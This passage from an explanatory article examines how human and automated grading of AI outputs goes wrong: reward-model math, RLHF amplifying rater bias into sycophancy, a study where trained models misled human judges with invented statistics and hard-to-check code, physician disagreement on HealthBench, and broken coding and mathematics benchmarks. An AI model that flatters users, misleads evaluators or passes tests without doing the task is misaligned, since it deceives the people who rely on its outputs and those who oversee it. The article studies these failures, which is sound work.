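where d is the score of the preferred answer minus the score of the other. Suppose a language model writes two reports on an X-ray from the running example that shows pneumonia behind the heart. Report A mentions a possible patch there, and report B confidently declares the lungs clear. If the reward model gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1, it is predicting a 73% chance that a rater will prefer A. The loss is 0.31 if the rater does prefer A and 1.31 if she prefers B. This is the cross-entropy loss for yes-or-no questions, with the difference between two scores in place of the single score z.

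The loss therefore has the same kind of minimum. If seven raters in ten prefer B, perhaps because they overlook the patch and B reads better, the loss is lowest when B's score is 0.85 higher than A's. The label records which report a rater preferred, and accuracy is only one of the things that may have influenced that choice.

The last stage of training can magnify the error. Developers usually penalise the language model for moving far from its original behaviour, and they choose the penalty's weight. An ideal learner multiplies the odds of writing B instead of A by e^(0.85 / weight). If the model originally wrote the two reports equally often and the weight is 0.2, it ends up writing B about 99% of the time, even though three raters in ten preferred A. The same process helps when the raters' mistakes are scattered, because it then works like a majority vote. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*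 (2026) gives conditions linking a bias in the preference data to a change in the model's behaviour.

OpenAI's InstructGPT was an early and influential use of the method. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang and colleagues reported that the raters who produced the training data agreed with each other about 73% of the time, and a separate group of raters about 77%. Two people choosing at random would agree half the time. If every comparison were equally difficult, 73% agreement would mean that each rater chose the more popular answer about 84% of the time. There were only 40 of these raters, all contractors. Högberg and colleagues quote the InstructGPT researchers' warning that they were "clearly not representative" of the people the models would affect. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a 2023 study in which language models that graded answers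 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other.

None of these figures measures how often the raters were right, and the raters shared some of their errors. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises an analysis by Sharma and colleagues of preference data from the AI company Anthropic. Raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, and training on such preferences sometimes made models less truthful. Researchers call models' tendency to agree with the user sycophancy. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become too flattering.

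### Does training on approval make mistakes more convincing?

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) compared people's approval of answers with the answers' correctness on two tasks with known solutions. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program.

For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models. One imitated people's judgements of arguments on this task, and the other came from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two models. For the programs, they had too few human judgements to fit a reward model. A pilot study found that people checked a program with an average of 2.4 simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests in the collection.

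They then hired 35 people to judge the arguments, with three minutes for each, and 10 students to judge the programs, with ten minutes for each. The last two columns of the table cover questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers approved before RLHF | Wrong answers approved after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
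| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), which accepts the result, reports that correctness fell 1.8 points with the general reward model. The trained models supported wrong answers with invented statistics and more consistent arguments. Their programs were harder to read, so the students had to rely on their own tests, which the wrong programs often passed. The students spent slightly longer on these programs than on the earlier ones, so they had not become lazier. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often.

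In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll challenged the experiment. They found that the published code cut each passage to a small fraction of its length before the model saw it. Using GPT-4o as a judge, they estimated that 86% to 88% of the shortened passages lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward model received no passage. When they repeated the training, the model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time. Because the model could not learn to answer correctly, it could raise its score only by becoming more persuasive.

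They then repeated the training for the general reward model, using the full passages and a newer language model that was allowed to reason step by step. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The original result therefore seems to depend on the older model or its prompt as well as on the missing text.

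The original researchers' reply appears in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong. They argue that many companies have to shorten their training texts, and say they deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long document. That is reasonable to study, but their paper had presented the set-up as standard practice without mentioning either restriction.

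The critics did not repeat the human part of the study, and nothing they found casts doubt on it. People who had the passage but only three minutes to use it approved 70% of one model's wrong answers. It is unclear how often ordinary training produces such a model, because a reward model without the passage can reward only how well an answer reads. The critics also tested only one of the three settings. They think the programming result, where the software cut about a third of the problem descriptions, may largely hold. They do not dispute that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead, and they say this has already happened in products trained on user feedback.

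### Physicians who grade a chatbot

Physicians given written criteria might judge more consistently than raters who simply pick a favourite answer, and HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of medical conversations, makes it possible to check. A physician reads a chatbot's answer and decides whether it meets a stated criterion, such as referring an emergency to a hospital. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 of these judgements by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, each pairing one answer with one criterion.

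The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases and judged the criterion met 77% of the time. These rates give a kappa of just under 0.4.

Borgohain and Mariathas then divided the variance in the verdicts among its sources. The identity of the physician accounted for 2.4% and the criterion for 15.8%. Neither explained the remaining 81.8%, which includes both disagreement between physicians and real differences between good and bad answers, because the calculation had no term for the individual case. The published figures can be used to separate the two roughly. With two graders, the variance within a case is half the rate of disagreement, or about 0.11 out of a total of 0.18. Disagreement therefore makes up roughly 60% of the variance, and differences between cases make up a little over 20 points of the 81.8%.

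It was very hard to predict which cases physicians would disagree on. Excluding the seven most unusual graders lowered the rate of disagreement by only 0.06 percentage points, and no medical specialty's rate differed clearly from any other's. A model that used the length and wording of the texts had an AUC of 0.58, where 0.5 is chance. A model that used a numerical summary of their meaning did no better than chance.

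Missing information was the best clue. In a separate exercise, physicians had marked which conversations lacked context or were ambiguously worded, and which involved a medical question with no settled answer.

| Type of conversation | Cases | Share disputed | Odds of dispute, compared with no uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 2,730 | 13.2% | 1 |
| Genuine medical ambiguity only | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 |
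| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 |

Genuine ambiguity may have made no difference because the graders were judging whether an answer met a criterion. Two doctors who are unsure about a treatment can still agree that the chatbot's answer mentioned the uncertainty. The estimate is also imprecise, with an odds ratio anywhere from 0.82 to 1.25. Filling in the missing context might reduce disagreement, though these categories explain only about 3% of the variation in which cases physicians disagreed on.

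The main weakness of the data is that 94% of the cases had exactly two graders. When two graders disagree, there is no majority, and nobody can tell whether one of them made a mistake or the profession is divided. A dispute rate of 22.5% could come mostly from occasional dissent, if physicians split 87 to 13 on every case, or from real controversy, if they split evenly on 45% of the cases and were unanimous on the rest. No physician graded the same case twice, so the data also cannot show how much of the disagreement is inconsistency within one person.

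### Answers that a machine checks

Even in programming and mathematics, where a computer can run a program or compare a number with the correct one, grading depends on people, because they write the tests and the answer keys.

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems taken from real software projects. A model receives a description of a fault and must change the code, and its answer counts as correct if it passes tests the model never sees. Three engineers reviewed each candidate problem before OpenAI published the set in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138.

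In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. One test required a function named "get_annotation", which the problem description didn't mention, so a working solution with any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out. One description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests covered three.

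OpenAI audited only problems that a strong model often failed, so the 59.4% applies to those problems and not to the whole set. It amounts to 82 of the 500 problems, or 16.4%. This is a minimum, because an audit of failures is good at finding tests that reject correct programs but will rarely find tests that accept wrong ones.

Solving a flawed problem can be a sign that a model has bypassed the skill being tested. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. On one of them, its written reasoning referred to a detail from the software's later release notes, which it had evidently seen in training. Like the model that copied the first reader's mistakes, it matched the reference largely without using that skill.

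OpenAI advised developers to use a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew that advice in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. The best models' scores had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A model that solved every sound task and failed every broken one would score about 70%, so the leading models must have passed some of the broken ones. In some cases, the tests were probably too lax and accepted incomplete solutions.

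FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems written and vetted by experts and run by the research organisation Epoch AI, also contained many faulty problems. *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* gives the original estimate of faulty problems as 7%. After a review in 2026, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* put the figure at 42%. Epoch corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12. The research-level problems, Tier 4, were no worse than the others, with 19 of 50 faulty.

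### Finding mistakes in the key

An expert who writes a very hard problem may be one of the few people able to check it. Once models solve such problems more reliably than the experts who write them, an error in the answer key can cause correct answers to be marked wrong. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* describes two problems that were found to be faulty while Epoch was testing GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 Pro should have received credit for both, and some other versions for one or both, so Epoch corrected the problems and the scores.

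The models' own answers can help expose such errors. If the answer to a problem is a large whole number, two solvers who make unrelated mistakes will hardly ever arrive at the same wrong value. So when several models give one number and the key gives another, the key is more likely to be wrong than the models. Agreement is much weaker evidence on a yes-or-no question, such as whether an X-ray shows pneumonia, because two readers who are both wrong always give the same answer. Models that learned from the same texts can still make the same mistake, so somebody has to check the mathematics. Checking is often easier than solving the problem from scratch, because the checker can compare two worked solutions and look for the step where they differ.

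Epoch AI and OpenAI both combined AI with human review. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that people would check them before any scores changed. The final figure was higher. For SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI used an automatic filter to pick out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then ran the tests and inspected the code, and a researcher made the final decision on each task. Separately, five engineers reviewed each task and formed their own opinions before seeing the filter's analysis, so that it wouldn't influence them. The agent-assisted review found 200 broken tasks, and the engineers' review found 249.

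The two groups differed most over tests that were too lax. The engineers named these as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents in 4.1%. If a model misses part of a task, a similar model may fail to detect that the tests don't cover that part. Both groups started from the tasks the filter had flagged, so their results don't show how many faults remain among the other 445. Checking a random sample of those would help, as it did for the retinal photographs on which the Thai graders and the algorithm agreed.

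Some new tests have no answer key. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) presents 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that nobody had solved as of August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. This removes the risk of a wrong answer in the key, but people still had to translate the problems into Lean. If a translation leaves out a condition, a model can prove the formal statement without solving the original problem.
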